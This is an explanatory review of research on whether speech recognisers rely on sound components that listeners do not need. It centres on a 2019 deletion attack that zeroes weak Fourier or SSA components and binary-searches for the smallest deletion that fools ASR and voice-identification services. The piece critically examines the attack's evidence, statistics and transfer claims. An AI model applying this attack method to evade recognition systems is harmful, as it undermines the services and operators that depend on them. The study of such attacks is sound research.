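# Do speech recognisers depend on sounds that people do not need?

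## How people and machines recognise speech

In automatic speech recognition (ASR), a computer converts recorded speech into text. Dictation software, home assistants and captioning services depend on it. Voice identification uses the same kind of recording to identify the speaker instead of the words, and some services use it to authenticate callers. To build either kind of system, engineers collect many recordings whose words or speakers they already know, and adjust a statistical model until its output matches those labels.

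People do the same two jobs with little effort. A machine that transcribes as accurately as a person may not use the same features of the sound. During training, a model can lower its error by using any regularity in the recordings that helps to predict the right words, whether or not people use it.

In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues at the University of Florida (2019) proposed the testable hypothesis that speech recognisers and voice identification systems both "rely on components of speech that are non-essential for human comprehension". A component here is one of the parts into which a mathematical transform splits a sound, for example a single frequency with its strength. They predicted that removing such components could dramatically reduce the machines' accuracy while leaving the recording clear to a listener. They wanted to help telephone callers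 evade automated surveillance. Their deletion attack, named Kenansville after a Florida town that appeared in a wrong transcript, sets the weakest components of a recording to zero and searches for the smallest deletion that makes the machine err.

### What "non-essential" can mean

The word covers at least three properties, and a component can have one without the others.

People may not need a sound because they cannot hear it. The ear cannot detect some sounds at all, and a loud sound also hides fainter sounds close to it in frequency or time, which is called masking. To test whether a change to a recording is audible, experimenters play the original and altered versions and ask listeners to tell them apart. If listeners do no better than chance, they cannot hear the change.

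Much of the sound in speech is audible but not needed to recognise the words. A traditional telephone line, for example, cuts off most sound above roughly 3,400 Hz. This makes a voice noticeably duller than it is in the room, but people can still hold a conversation. The relevant measure here is intelligibility, meaning how much of the wording listeners get right, which is tested by having them write down what they heard.

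Finally, a component may be unnecessary for recognising who is speaking, which is a separate task from recognising the words. Listeners can judge a talker's gender even from speech reduced to a few broad frequency bands. *Speech intelligibility and talker gender classification with noise-vocoded and tone-vocoded speech* attributes this to traces of the voice's pitch and of the length of the vocal tract, and success with the words largely to slower changes in loudness. The cues to a voice can also be separated from one another. Fellowes, Remez and Rubin, in *Perceiving the sex and identity of a sine-wave talker*, report that people can identify individual talkers from a few gliding tones, but that when they are wrong they often mistake a man for a woman or a woman for a man.

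Abdullah and colleagues' hypothesis concerns comprehension, but their abstract shifts to perception when it suggests that models learn aspects of speech "generally not perceived by human subjects". They also describe the changes that the attack makes as imperceptible. Their listeners transcribed a telephone conversation, which tests comprehension and cannot show that nobody heard a difference. The wording of the hypothesis also suits voice identification poorly. A system that tells speakers apart ought to use parts of the sound that do not matter to the words, so relying on them would not be a defect. For this task, the right comparison is with how well people recognise the speaker.

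### From sound wave to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, commonly 16,000 per second, that trace the air pressure at the microphone. In the standard design of a recogniser, as Abdullah and colleagues describe it, filters first remove noise and high frequencies, because most speech lies between about 300 and 3,000 Hz. The software then cuts the signal into short overlapping frames. A new frame typically starts every 10 milliseconds and lasts 25, so the mouth and tongue barely move within each frame.

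Each frame then goes through the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which rewrites its N samples x₀, x₁, …, x_(N−1) as a set of sine waves:

fₖ = Σ xₙ · exp(−j · 2π · k · n / N), summed over n = 0, …, N−1, for k = 0, …, N−1, with j = √−1

Each fₖ is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the sine wave that completes k cycles within the frame, and its angle, the phase, gives that wave's position in time. At 16,000 samples a second, a 25-millisecond frame has 400 samples, and the frequencies are 40 Hz apart. The transform is invertible, so no information has been lost so far, and the frame can be rebuilt exactly from the full set of fₖ. The deletion attack sets some fₖ to zero before rebuilding the frame, which removes those frequencies from the sound.

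The losses begin at the next step, where the software keeps the magnitudes and drops the phases. It then adds up the energy within a few dozen overlapping bands spaced along the mel scale, which follows listeners' judgements of pitch. A common formula for the scale is 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700) for a frequency f in hertz. A step from 200 to 300 Hz covers about six times as many mels as a step from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Summing the energy across a wide band removes fine frequency detail.

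The recogniser then takes the logarithm of each band's energy, since people perceive loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale. Many systems also apply a discrete cosine transform, which turns the log energies into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). Engineers usually keep only the first dozen or so, which describe the spectrum's broad peaks and valleys but not its finer ripples.

The mel bands and the logarithm therefore partly imitate hearing, and the rest is mostly engineering convenience. A faint component that shares a band with a strong one gets lost in the sum, somewhat as it would in the ear. But if it falls in a neighbouring band, it keeps its own entry among the features even when masking would make it inaudible to a listener, because the standard chain has no step that removes masked sounds.

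The logarithm also bears directly on the 2019 hypothesis, because it means that a recogniser of this design can receive a large change where a listener receives a very small one. Suppose that one band holds a ten-thousandth of the energy in a frame. The natural logarithm of that share is −9.2. Deleting the band removes only 0.01 per cent of the frame's energy, but zero has no logarithm, so the software substitutes a small floor value. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, the entry drops to −23.0. This drop of 13.8 is larger than the 9.2 that separates the faint band from the total energy of the frame. In real deletions, energy from neighbouring frequencies leaks into the gap, but the entry still falls.

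The trained model then converts the sequence of features into letters, words or phonemes (the component sounds of speech, of which English has 44). A separate language model often helps to choose between candidates that sound alike by identifying the more likely string of words. Voice identification follows the same steps except the last, which returns one label for the speaker.

The systems that Abdullah and colleagues attacked show how much the parts of speech recognisers varied even in 2019. One was CMU Sphinx, an older open-source recogniser that uses statistical methods and little deep learning. Another was a version of Deep Speech 1, a neural network that took MFCCs as input. Its successor, Deep Speech 2, took the spectrogram, the frame-by-frame record of frequency strengths. The rest were commercial services from Google, Facebook and Microsoft whose workings are not public. Abdullah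 and colleagues targeted the stages before the model because those stages, unlike the models, are similar across systems.

Recognisers have changed since then, though the processing that prepares sound for the networks has changed less than the networks themselves. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) already examined transformers, which relate every stretch of the input to every other, alongside the older convolutional and recurrent networks. OpenAI's Whisper, a transformer from 2022, still starts from the logarithms of mel-band energies but skips the cosine transform, and its developers trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, from 2020, replaces the fixed steps with filters learned from the raw waveform, so phase and fine detail can reach the model. Much larger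 and messier training data may matter more than either design, because fewer kinds of sound are new to a recogniser trained on bad microphones, compressed files and street noise.

### How people manage with so little of the signal

Speech is redundant. Evidence for each sound is spread over several frequencies and over time, and a consonant changes the vowels around it. Grammar and meaning further narrow the choice of words. Psychologists have measured this redundancy by removing large parts of the signal and counting how much listeners still identify correctly.

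Miller and Licklider (1950) ran the classic experiment on interrupted speech, reported in *The intelligibility of interrupted speech*. They played lists of single-syllable words, switched the sound on and off at regular intervals, and varied the length of the pieces. With the speech on for half of the time, listeners recognised most of the words as long as the pieces were short. A later summary, in *Auditory grouping is necessary to understand interrupted mosaic speech stimuli*, gives the scores as around 80 per cent for pieces of up to about 80 milliseconds and about 50 per cent for pieces of half a second. This decline makes sense because short gaps leave several samples of every word, whereas a half-second gap can remove a whole word. Listeners had no surrounding sentence to help them, so the result also shows that much of the redundancy in speech is in the sound and not only in the listener's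 knowledge of what people tend to say.

Sine-wave speech reduces a sentence to three pure tones. Each tone follows the frequency and strength of one formant, a resonance of the vocal tract that shows up as a peak in the spectrum. This removes the pulsing of the vocal cords and the hiss of consonants such as "s". To someone who does not expect speech, the result sounds like several whistles at once. Remez, Rubin and colleagues (1981) nevertheless found, in *Speech perception without traditional speech cues*, that listeners could identify a sentence from its three-tone replica.

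Many listeners struggle to understand sine-wave speech at first. In the 1981 study, 18 people heard the sentence "Where were you a year ago?" with no hint of what it was. Nearly half described it as something like speech, and two wrote it down correctly. Others did better once the experimenters told them to listen for speech, though many still could not transcribe it. Tóth (2003), in *Sine-wave speech*, a mailing-list post, gives the study's average as 2.8 of the sentence's seven syllables. When he tried a similar experiment, barely one or two of about ten people could make out a single word. Listeners can do much better with a little practice. *Hemispheric Asymmetries in Speech Perception* describes 16 young adults who, after very little training, got about 87 per cent of the key words in three-tone versions of simple everyday sentences. These sentences differed from the 1981 one, so the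 figures are not a strict before-and-after comparison. Still, training does not alter the sound, so any improvement it brings comes from the listener.

Listeners also use their knowledge of the language to fill some of the gaps in the signal. Rubin (2005), who wrote the original software, observes in *SWS*, his unpublished history of the technique, that non-native speakers usually do very poorly with English sine-wave speech.

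Shannon, Zeng and colleagues (1995), in *Speech Recognition with Primarily Temporal Cues*, removed frequency detail instead. They split speech into a few broad bands, traced the slow rise and fall of loudness in each, and used each trace to control the loudness of a band of noise covering the same frequencies. The result sounds like a few hisses that swell and fade. They tested recognition of consonants, vowels and simple sentences. *Speech recognition with minimal spectral cues* (Shannon, Zeng and colleagues, 1994), the conference abstract that preceded the paper, lists 16 consonants, each between two "a" sounds, and eight vowels, each between an "h" and a "d". With three or four bands, recognition was nearly perfect.

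The authors took this to mean that changes over time carry most of the message. Loizou and Dorman, in *The role of temporal and spectral cues in speech recognition*, interpret the same result differently. They argue that a few bands already give reasonable frequency resolution, so frequency may still matter just as much but need little detail. The dispute makes little difference to the 2019 hypothesis, since on either reading listeners can do without the fine structure of the spectrum.

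People can understand speech in a quiet room without much of its frequency detail. According to *Relative Contributions of Spectral and Temporal Cues to Korean Phoneme Recognition*, three or four frequency bands are enough for simple sentences in quiet, while more complex material in noise requires 30 or more for the same score. *Auditory grouping* reports that interruptions made speech much harder to understand when it had already been coarsened in time and frequency, although unaltered speech remains intelligible when interrupted. Whether people need a given detail therefore depends on the listening conditions and on what else is missing. A recogniser trained on noisy telephone calls might benefit from detail that a listener in a quiet room does not need.

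The redundancy also exposes a weakness in how the hypothesis is worded. In *Demos*, a page from Haskins Laboratories, where sine-wave speech began, Rubin, Remez and Pardo say that no acoustic element is essential for perceiving speech. If they are right, nearly every component is non-essential to people when considered on its own, because others can stand in for it. A machine that relied on any component would then satisfy the hypothesis, even if it processed sound exactly as people do. The hypothesis has substance only if it claims a difference between people and machines, namely that removing some set of components together makes machines fail but leaves people able to understand the speech.

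### Measures of error and of change

To find such a difference an experimenter has to count mistakes and also to measure how much of the sound has changed.

The usual count for recognisers is the word error rate (WER). One lines up the transcript with the words actually spoken, adds the wrong words (S), the missing words (D) and the added words (I), and divides by the number of words spoken (N):

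WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the speaker says "where were you a year ago" and the machine returns "were you a year ago now", one word is missing and one is extra, so the word error rate (WER) is 2/6, or 33 per cent. An empty transcript scores 100 per cent, and a long invented one can score more. Experiments with listeners usually report the share of words, key words or syllables that people got right, which ignores anything they added. A score of 87 per cent of key words is therefore not the same as a WER of 13 per cent, and a comparison of people with machines has to score both the same way.

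For the size of the change, Abdullah and colleagues use the mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squared difference between the original samples x and the altered samples y:

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (xₙ − yₙ)²

Here N is the number of samples. MSE depends on volume: turn both recordings up to twice the amplitude and it quadruples, though nothing of interest has changed. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) avoids this by comparing the change δ = y − x with the original sound:

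SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖) decibels, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples

A higher SNR means a smaller change. At 20 decibels the change has a tenth of the speech's amplitude and a hundredth of its energy, and at 40 decibels it has a hundredth of the amplitude. In the deletion attack, δ is what the attack removed, with its sign reversed. The sine waves of the DFT are independent of one another, so their energies add up, and deleting components that together hold 1 per cent of a recording's energy gives an SNR of 20 decibels.

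Neither measure accounts for how people hear. A hiss masked by a loud vowel can have the same SNR as a click in a silence, but people notice only the click. Listening tests are therefore needed even when the measured distortion is low.

### Two explanations, and what a fair test needs

Suppose a recogniser fails on a recording with its faint components removed, but people still understand it. There are two quite different possible explanations.

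The reliance explanation is that the deleted components carried information about the words and the machine was using it. Abdullah and colleagues take this view, writing that the systems "have unintentionally learned to depend on these low intensity components". The unfamiliar-input explanation is that the machine fails because sound with components set to zero is unlike anything in its training data, whether or not those components carried information. Natural recordings nearly always contain some faint energy at every frequency, from breath, room echo or the microphone itself, so a model trained without empty frequency bands has no examples from which to learn how to handle them. The logarithm fits both explanations equally well, because it enlarges whatever information the weak bands hold and also turns an empty band into an extreme value.

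People can have similar trouble with sine-wave speech, whose tones leave out the hiss and voice pulses of natural speech. Most people who heard the 1981 sentence unprepared failed to transcribe it. Listeners with brief training do well on such sentences without the missing sounds, so much of the initial difficulty must come from unfamiliarity rather than from a need for those sounds.

A fair test of the hypothesis must give people and machines the same altered items, because a listener who hears a whole conversation can guess a damaged word from context that a machine given only that word lacks. The alteration must not reduce people's recognition by more than a limit set in advance, and the test needs enough listeners and items to detect a loss that would matter. A statistically non-significant difference is weak evidence that there is no difference, particularly in a small sample.

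The machines' errors on the altered recordings need to be compared with their errors on the unaltered ones. An attack that keeps deleting sound until the transcript is wrong will almost always succeed, so the useful measure is the amount it had to delete, compared with the amount of deletion people tolerate. A further test is to damage the same recordings in another way at the same SNR, for instance by adding noise. If the machines fail just as often, deleting the faint components is no more harmful to them than the other damage.

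This evidence does not yet show whether the recogniser fails because it needs the removed sounds or because the gaps themselves disrupt it. The most direct test is to fill the gaps with something that carries no information about the words, such as noise at the same level as the removed sound. If recognition recovers, the machine did not need the lost information, and the gaps caused the errors. If it does not recover, the machine more likely relied on that information, although the filler might also be unfamiliar to it. Another test is to retrain the recogniser on speech with the faint components deleted. Good results would show that the remaining sound holds enough information for a machine, but not which cues the original model used, because training can replace one set of cues with another.

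One can also measure how far an altered recording lies from ordinary speech. Adolfi and colleagues measure sparsity, the degree to which a few components hold most of a signal's energy, and show that artificial distortions push speech away from its natural range of sparsity. Deleting the weakest components necessarily makes a spectrum sparser. If recognisers fail because the altered speech is unfamiliar, errors should rise with distance from the training data, whichever components are missing. If they fail because they rely on the deleted components, then of two deletions that lie equally far from natural speech, the one that removed more information about the words should cause more errors. Both causes may well contribute to a single recogniser's errors.

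## The 2019 experiments that removed faint components

Abdullah and colleagues posted their paper in October 2019 and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2021. In the first version, they argue that governments cannot hire enough people to listen to every telephone call, so governments use recognisers to turn calls into searchable text and voice identification to name the callers. They wanted to let a dissident speak on the phone so that the other person would understand but the software would not.

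This purpose explains much of the design. A dissident does not know which recogniser the government uses and can query it rarely or never. The speech has to be altered almost instantly, and the changes have to survive transmission over a mobile network. But the dissident does not need to control which wrong words the recogniser produces. The 2021 version drops the surveillance motive but keeps the main results. Others have since pursued the same aim. *For Human Ears Only*, presented in 2025, describes VoiceSecure, a microphone module that adjusts speech in real time to hide both the words and the speaker's identity from machines. One of its developers told Maryland Today, in *New AI Tool Fights Back Against Online Speech Eavesdropping*, that a mother should still recognise her son's voice on a call.

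### Deleting, rebuilding and searching

The attack splits a recording into components, sets to zero every component weaker than a chosen strength, called the discard threshold, and rebuilds a sound wave from the rest. It then sends the result to the recogniser and compares the new transcript with the one for the original recording. If the two match, the attack raises the threshold and deletes more. If they differ, it lowers the threshold to see whether deleting less would also change the transcript.

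Trying every deletion in turn would take up to n queries for n components. A binary search takes about log₂ n, because each query halves the remaining range. A one-second recording at 16,000 samples a second has 16,000 Fourier components, and 14 halvings narrow that to one, so the experiments' limit of 15 queries is enough for a spoken word. Earlier attacks that worked without inside knowledge of the recogniser needed hundreds of thousands of queries. The search assumes that a recogniser that fails at one level of deletion also fails at every higher level. If the recogniser sometimes succeeds at a higher level, the search will still find a point at which the transcript changes, though perhaps not the smallest deletion that changes it.

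No step in this loop involves a listener. *Compensating Removed Frequency Components* (2023), a paper on defending against the attack, describes the search as running until people cannot notice a difference, but the 2019 algorithm never checks this. Its authors reason that weaker components are less perceptible. *Attacks as Defenses* (2022), on audio puzzles for keeping bots out of websites, calls them inaudible. But people may still hear a weak component if no strong one is close enough in frequency to mask it.

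Abdullah and colleagues ran the attack with both the DFT, which splits sound into a fixed set of sine waves, and singular spectrum analysis (SSA), which derives its components from the recording itself. Standard SSA slides a short window along the signal, stacks the overlapping pieces into a matrix and finds the patterns, called eigenvectors, that best account for them. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the signal's energy follows it. SSA then drops the patterns with small eigenvalues and averages the overlapping pieces back together. Engineers use this procedure to remove noise, and the attack uses it to remove components until the recogniser can no longer transcribe the recording.

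The DFT version removes specific frequencies completely. An SSA pattern usually contains several frequencies, and other patterns may contain the same ones, so deleting a pattern may not completely remove any frequency.

### Single words

For the main test, the researchers downloaded recordings of the 1,000 most common English words from Shtooka, a public collection of spoken words. They attacked five recognisers: Sphinx, Deep Speech 1, Facebook's Wit and two Google models. Google offered its "Normal" model for clean speech, such as commands to a home assistant, and trained its "Phone" model on call audio.

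All five systems lost accuracy as the deletions grew, and each failed on at least 85 per cent of the words within the study's limit on distortion. Deep Speech 1 declined sharply, and Google's Phone model did better than its Normal model under both versions of the attack. Sphinx uses older methods, but it stayed accurate for longer than Deep Speech 1 under both versions, and under SSA it was the most accurate system as the distortion approached the limit. SSA needed less distortion overall to cause errors, and under it every system recognised half of the words or fewer before the MSE reached 0.0100.

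The authors suggest that training on noisy calls made the Phone model less sensitive to the attack. This fits the unfamiliar-input explanation, since such calls expose a recogniser to damaged and missing sound. It also fits the reliance explanation, because a model is less likely to learn to use faint detail that its training recordings often lack. When the authors trained small keyword recognisers on altered speech, the recognisers also became less sensitive to the attack, but lost accuracy on ordinary speech.

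Any transcript of a single word that differed from the original transcript counted as a failure. The paper mentions no allowance for the many common words that sound alike, such as "their" and "there", although a change from one to the other is not a mishearing.

The 85 per cent figure also depends on where the authors set the limit of human comprehension. They used the average MSE of speech compressed by GSM, the software used on second-generation mobile phones, and treated any recording with a larger error as incomprehensible. They call this limit extremely conservative, because people understand ordinary calls with larger errors. Speech sent over LTE, a newer mobile network, had an MSE of 0.0181.

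That shows only that people tolerate errors of this size from a telephone system. Engineers design speech codecs to put errors where listeners will mind them least, whereas the attack deletes components based on their strength alone. At the same MSE, it might harm intelligibility more than a codec does, or less. The authors report no scored listening test on the 1,000 words. They say only that manual listening revealed no perceivable drop in quality at an MSE of 0.0100, without giving the number of listeners.

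An MSE of 0.0100 may be a large change. The paper does not state the scale of the recordings, but software commonly stores samples as numbers between −1 and 1. On that scale, the deleted sound would have a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 0.1. Even a loud recording, with an RMS amplitude of 0.2, would have lost a quarter of its energy, giving an SNR of only 6 decibels. A quieter recording would have lost a larger share. A different scale would give a different SNR, so without knowing the scale one cannot tell whether the deleted components were faint when taken together.

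*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022), which repeated the attack, notes that the released samples were made from lower-quality recordings than its own clean test set. The attack may therefore work best on speech that recognisers already find difficult.

### Other kinds of damage

Abdullah and colleagues compared the attack with cruder ways of spoiling a recording. They added white noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies, to 100 recordings of single words. The noise caused Google's service to get 35 per cent of them wrong. They measured quality with PESQ, a software-computed score for telephone speech that runs from 1 (bad) to 5 (high). The noisy recordings averaged 1.06.

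The 2021 version adds a test in which the authors deleted random stretches of sound across all frequencies. Removing 20 per cent of the recording in 20-millisecond pieces caused errors in 26 per cent of the words, at a PESQ of 2.6. Removing 35 per cent in 35-millisecond pieces raised the errors to 71 per cent and lowered the PESQ to 1.7. The authors conclude that their attack can fool a recogniser while keeping the speech intelligible, and that crude damage cannot. But they give no PESQ score for their own attack and no MSE for the noise or the random deletions, so the comparison does not show how the attack compares with other damage of the same size.

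White noise strong enough to push quality almost to the bottom of the scale must have buried many of the faint components, yet Google's recogniser still got about two thirds of the words right. If it had depended heavily on those components, it should have failed more often. This result favours the unfamiliar-input explanation, because developers routinely train recognisers on noisy speech, but few natural recordings have frequencies with no energy at all. The evidence is indirect, because the paper does not report the noise level or compare noise and deletion at equal strength on the same words.

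Another of their controls comes close to testing that explanation. The researchers reasoned that a recogniser has trouble with sounds unlike those in its training data, and they made such sounds by raising samples within one phoneme to the highest amplitude in the recording. Against Google's Normal model, this succeeded 10 per cent of the time when they replaced 1 per cent of a phoneme's samples, and 43 per cent of the time when they replaced the whole phoneme. More than half of the attempts therefore failed even when the whole phoneme was grossly unnatural, which suggests that strangeness alone is not always enough. However, the researchers also remark that these spikes resembled distortions common on telephone calls, so they may not have been so strange to Google's model.

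### Vowels and single phonemes

For longer speech, the authors used TIMIT, a standard collection in which 630 people each read ten sentences and annotators marked where every phoneme starts and ends. They chose 24 speakers, half of them women, from four regions of the United States. This gave 240 recordings with 7,600 phonemes. They altered one phoneme at a time and left the rest of the sentence intact.

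With the DFT version of the attack, vowels were the most vulnerable phonemes in every system tested and needed the lowest thresholds. The authors suggest that recognisers overfit to vowels, which are common and have regular formants. A simpler possibility is that the attack removes more of a vowel than of some other sounds. A vowel concentrates its energy at a few strong frequencies, while an "s" spreads its energy fairly evenly over a wide range. If the threshold is a fraction of the strongest component, the attack deletes most of a vowel's spectrum but leaves much of an "s". The paper sometimes treats the threshold this way and sometimes as a share of the components to delete, so it is hard to say how much of each vowel the attack removed.

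Under SSA, all phonemes were about equally vulnerable. If recognisers failed because they had lost information in the faint parts of vowels, one would expect vowels to be especially vulnerable under SSA too. The researchers think that models probably learn characteristics that depend on the DFT, since many systems compute it when extracting features. If so, the form of the damage matters as well as the information lost. Exact gaps in the spectrum cannot be the whole cause, though, because SSA leaves fewer of them than the DFT does and still harmed the recognition of single words more at the same distortion.

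The most striking failures came from a very small change. The authors deleted half of the components within a single window of 31 milliseconds, the average length of a phoneme, and measured how far the transcript of the whole sentence changed. They turned each transcript into a list of word counts and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The result is 1 if two transcripts contain the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. In one of Google's transcripts, "then the choreographer must arbitrate" became "Democrat ographer must arbitrate". The phrases have five and four words and share two, so their similarity is 2/√20, or 0.45.

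| Recogniser | Average similarity after altering one phoneme |
|---|---|
| Wit | 0.36 |
| Deep Speech 1 | 0.4 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.7 |
| Google (Normal) | 0.78 |

The authors interpret Wit's score to mean that one damaged phoneme spoils the next seven words out of ten, and Google's to mean that it spoils two. The measure cannot establish this. Wit transcribed one sentence of eleven words as "nope" and another as "stop". A few complete failures like these, mixed with many undamaged sentences, could give the same average as a steady loss of words.

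The wrongly transcribed words do not always come after the altered sound, either. Abdullah and colleagues altered a sound in the last word of "the emperor had a mean temper", and Google returned "syempre Hanuman Temple", so nearly all of the lost words came before the change. In the sentence about the choreographer, the two words before the altered one were also lost, while the two after it survived. A recogniser that compares candidates for a whole sentence can revise earlier words based on later ones. Cosine similarity ignores word order, so the averages cannot show in which direction the errors spread. An example on the paper's page of samples fits the authors' account better, with "don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that" becoming "don't ask me cherimoya drag attack".

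They did not play these sentences to listeners, but assumed that losing so little would not affect comprehension. That assumption is almost certainly right, because Miller and Licklider's listeners recognised most isolated words with half of the sound switched off in short pieces, and these sentences lost only half of the components for a thirtieth of a second. The test is therefore good evidence that some recognisers in 2019 were far more fragile than people. It is weaker evidence that the recognisers relied on faint components, because the authors did not measure how other equally brief damage would change the same similarity scores. Altering single phonemes in this way also sometimes made a Microsoft voice identification service name the wrong speaker.

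### Changes inside one recogniser

The 2019 version includes an attempt to find where the failure arises. Abdullah and colleagues had a copy of Deep Speech 2 on their own computers, so they could record the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes on to the next. They did this for the original recording x and the altered recording x* of each word, and computed the relative change at each layer l:

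Δhˡ = ‖hˡ(x) − hˡ(x*)‖ / ‖hˡ(x)‖

Here hˡ stands for the activations of that layer. The change was largest in the early, convolutional layers, which extract features from the spectrogram. It shrank in the recurrent layers, which combine evidence over time, but did not vanish before the output. The authors conclude that the convolutional layers are the main source of the vulnerability.

Both explanations predict this pattern. Missing information and unfamiliar gaps would each disturb the feature-extracting layers first, and later layers could use the surrounding sound to correct part of the disturbance. Telling the explanations apart would require the same measurement for another change of equal size, such as added noise, and for altered words that the network still transcribed correctly. The authors report neither. Their copy of Deep Speech 2 came from a volunteer project with less varied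 training data than the original system, and they left it out of the main results on single words. The 2021 version omits this analysis.

When the authors altered 266 TIMIT recordings with a fixed setting and sent them to Google, a fifth produced no transcript. In the 2021 version, Abdullah and colleagues write that recognisers often returned nothing, apparently treating the input as noise, although the authors could still understand the words. Similarly, many unprepared listeners did not hear sine-wave speech as speech. The missing transcripts are what one would expect if the altered sound was unfamiliar to the recognisers. A recogniser that had lost only some useful detail might be more likely to return a wrong word than none, although losing enough detail could also leave it without a confident guess.

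The authors made these recordings to test a method for detecting attacks. The method transcribes a recording and then its first half alone, and raises an alarm if the two transcripts are inconsistent. It works well against attacks that plant a chosen false sentence, because cutting the recording tends to break up that sentence. Against the deletion attack, which plants no sentence, the detector scored 0.527 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.936 in earlier work on other attacks. The authors had left out recordings with blank transcripts, which the detector would have treated as harmless because both transcripts would be blank.

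### Over a telephone network

The researchers also tested whether the attack would work on a real call. They sent altered recordings that had already fooled a recogniser through the internet and AT&T's LTE network to an iPhone 6, then transcribed what arrived. Many still produced errors. The DFT version kept more of its effect overall than the SSA version, but results varied by system. Wit and Deep Speech often transcribed the DFT recordings correctly.

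In principle, playing the altered recordings over a phone call could roughly test the effect of filling the gaps with uninformative sound, because a phone network compresses speech, adds errors and is unlikely to preserve exact zeros in the spectrum. Recordings that were recognised correctly after the call would support the explanation that the recogniser had failed because the input was unfamiliar, while those that still failed would support the explanation that it relies on the removed components.

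But the network can cause errors by itself. The authors report the percentage of altered recordings that were still wrong after the call, but not the percentage for unaltered recordings sent the same way. Some of the remaining errors may therefore have come from the network.

The attack would also have to run during a conversation. The authors cite a measurement in which an Android phone computed a DFT of 4,096 samples in about half a millisecond. In 2021 they added that the phone must find the word or phoneme to alter while the person is speaking, and left this to future work.

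### The estimated transfer table

A dissident who cannot query the government's recogniser has to prepare the speech on a different one and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the government's. Abdullah and colleagues publish a table of transfer probabilities for the SSA version, but they estimated these from distortion levels rather than by playing one system's altered recordings to another.

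For each recogniser g, they took the 1,000 altered words that had fooled it and computed the average MSE. They then counted how many of the words made for another recogniser, f, had at least that much distortion:

P(f → g) = (number of words made for f with MSE ≥ average MSE for g) / 1,000

| Recogniser to be fooled | Words made for Sphinx | Words made for Google (Phone) | Words made for Google (Normal) | Words made for Wit | Words made for Deep Speech 1 |
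|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx | 100% | 42% | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| Google (Phone) | 21% | 100% | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| Google (Normal) | 74% | 78% | 100% | 10% | 7% |
| Wit | 81% | 83% | 65% | 100% | 31% |
| Deep Speech 1 | 80% | 87% | 70% | 52% | 100% |

The method assumes that any word distorted by more than a system's average MSE will fool that system. But words differ in how much can be deleted before they are misrecognised, and systems may be sensitive to different deletions, so a heavily altered word might fool one recogniser and not another. The formula would also understate success on the table's diagonal, where the true figure is 100 per cent because every word made for a system has already fooled it. Some of those words must fall below their own average unless all have exactly the same MSE.

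The printed numbers are also inconsistent with the formula. Of the words made for Google's Phone model, 42 per cent reach the average for Sphinx and 78 per cent reach the average for Google's Normal model, so Sphinx must have the higher average. But of the words made for Wit, 14 per cent reach the average for Sphinx and 10 per cent reach the average for Google's Normal model, so Sphinx must have the lower average. These can't both be true, so the authors must have calculated at least some entries differently from their description.

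The 2021 version relies on the table to claim that an attacker can run the search on a local recogniser and then fool any unknown system with high confidence, without querying it. This claim is stronger than the earlier version's, yet by the paper's own estimate, the words made for Google's Phone model would fool Sphinx only 42 per cent of the time. Measuring transfer directly requires playing the altered recordings to the other systems, as later researchers did.

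### The listening study

To test whether people could still understand altered speech, the researchers recruited 89 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded 23 who did not finish and five who had taken part twice, which left 61. Each person received an automated phone call with a recorded conversation of about a minute and typed out what they heard. The researchers did not tell the listeners that parts of the conversation had been altered.

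The researchers scored a transcription as correct only if it matched the original phoneme for phoneme. With a male voice, 60 of the 61 listeners were correct on unaltered speech and 56 on altered speech. With a female voice, 60 were correct on unaltered speech and 61 on altered speech. For their statistical test, they report average scores of 0.98 for unaltered speech and 0.90 for altered speech, with p = 0.024, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 2.4 per cent of the time if the alteration made no difference. Because they had set their cut-off at 0.01, they called the gap non-significant and concluded that the alteration creates "no obstacle for human comprehension".

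A strict cut-off demands stronger evidence to claim a difference. That normally makes a researcher's task harder, but here the authors hoped to find no difference, so it made their preferred conclusion easier to reach. Under the more common cut-off of 0.05, they would have had to report that the attack reduced comprehension.

For the male voice, the test statistic, t(60) = −2.315, would result if five of the 61 listeners failed only on the altered speech and nobody failed only on the unaltered speech. (This implies 55 correct answers on altered speech, which matches the average of 0.90 but is one fewer than the authors list.) The loss would then be about 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 15. On a phone call, a loss of 15 points would matter, but a loss of 1 hardly would. Listeners showed no loss with the female voice. The study does not prove that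 the attack harmed comprehension, either, because a t-test is not ideal for yes-or-no scores and an exact test of five failures against none gives p = 0.06.

The sample was too small to settle the matter, apparently because of a planning mistake. The authors say they needed 51 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect size of 0.05 at a significance cut-off of 0.01, but an effect that small would take roughly 4,700 people. A sample of 51 suits an effect size of 0.5, an average loss of half a standard deviation. The observed loss was about 0.3 standard deviations, smaller than the study could reliably detect.

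The authors also judged the transcriptions by hand and found 11 per cent of them incorrect, mostly because sentences were missing from the beginning, possibly because those listeners started typing late. This check did not separate errors in the altered parts from errors elsewhere, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the attack.

Context may explain some of the difference between listeners and recognisers. The recognisers in the main test received isolated words, while listeners heard passages that included stock phrases such as "How's work going?" and "I am really sorry to hear that". A person can guess these from part of the sound, especially after hearing "How are you?".

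The paper also gives neither the discard threshold nor the MSE for the passages that the listeners heard, so readers cannot tell how much was deleted. Even perfect scores would have shown only that people can cope with some amount of deletion, which may have been far less than the amount that made the recognisers fail on 85 per cent of the words.

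## Repeating the test on other speech recognisers

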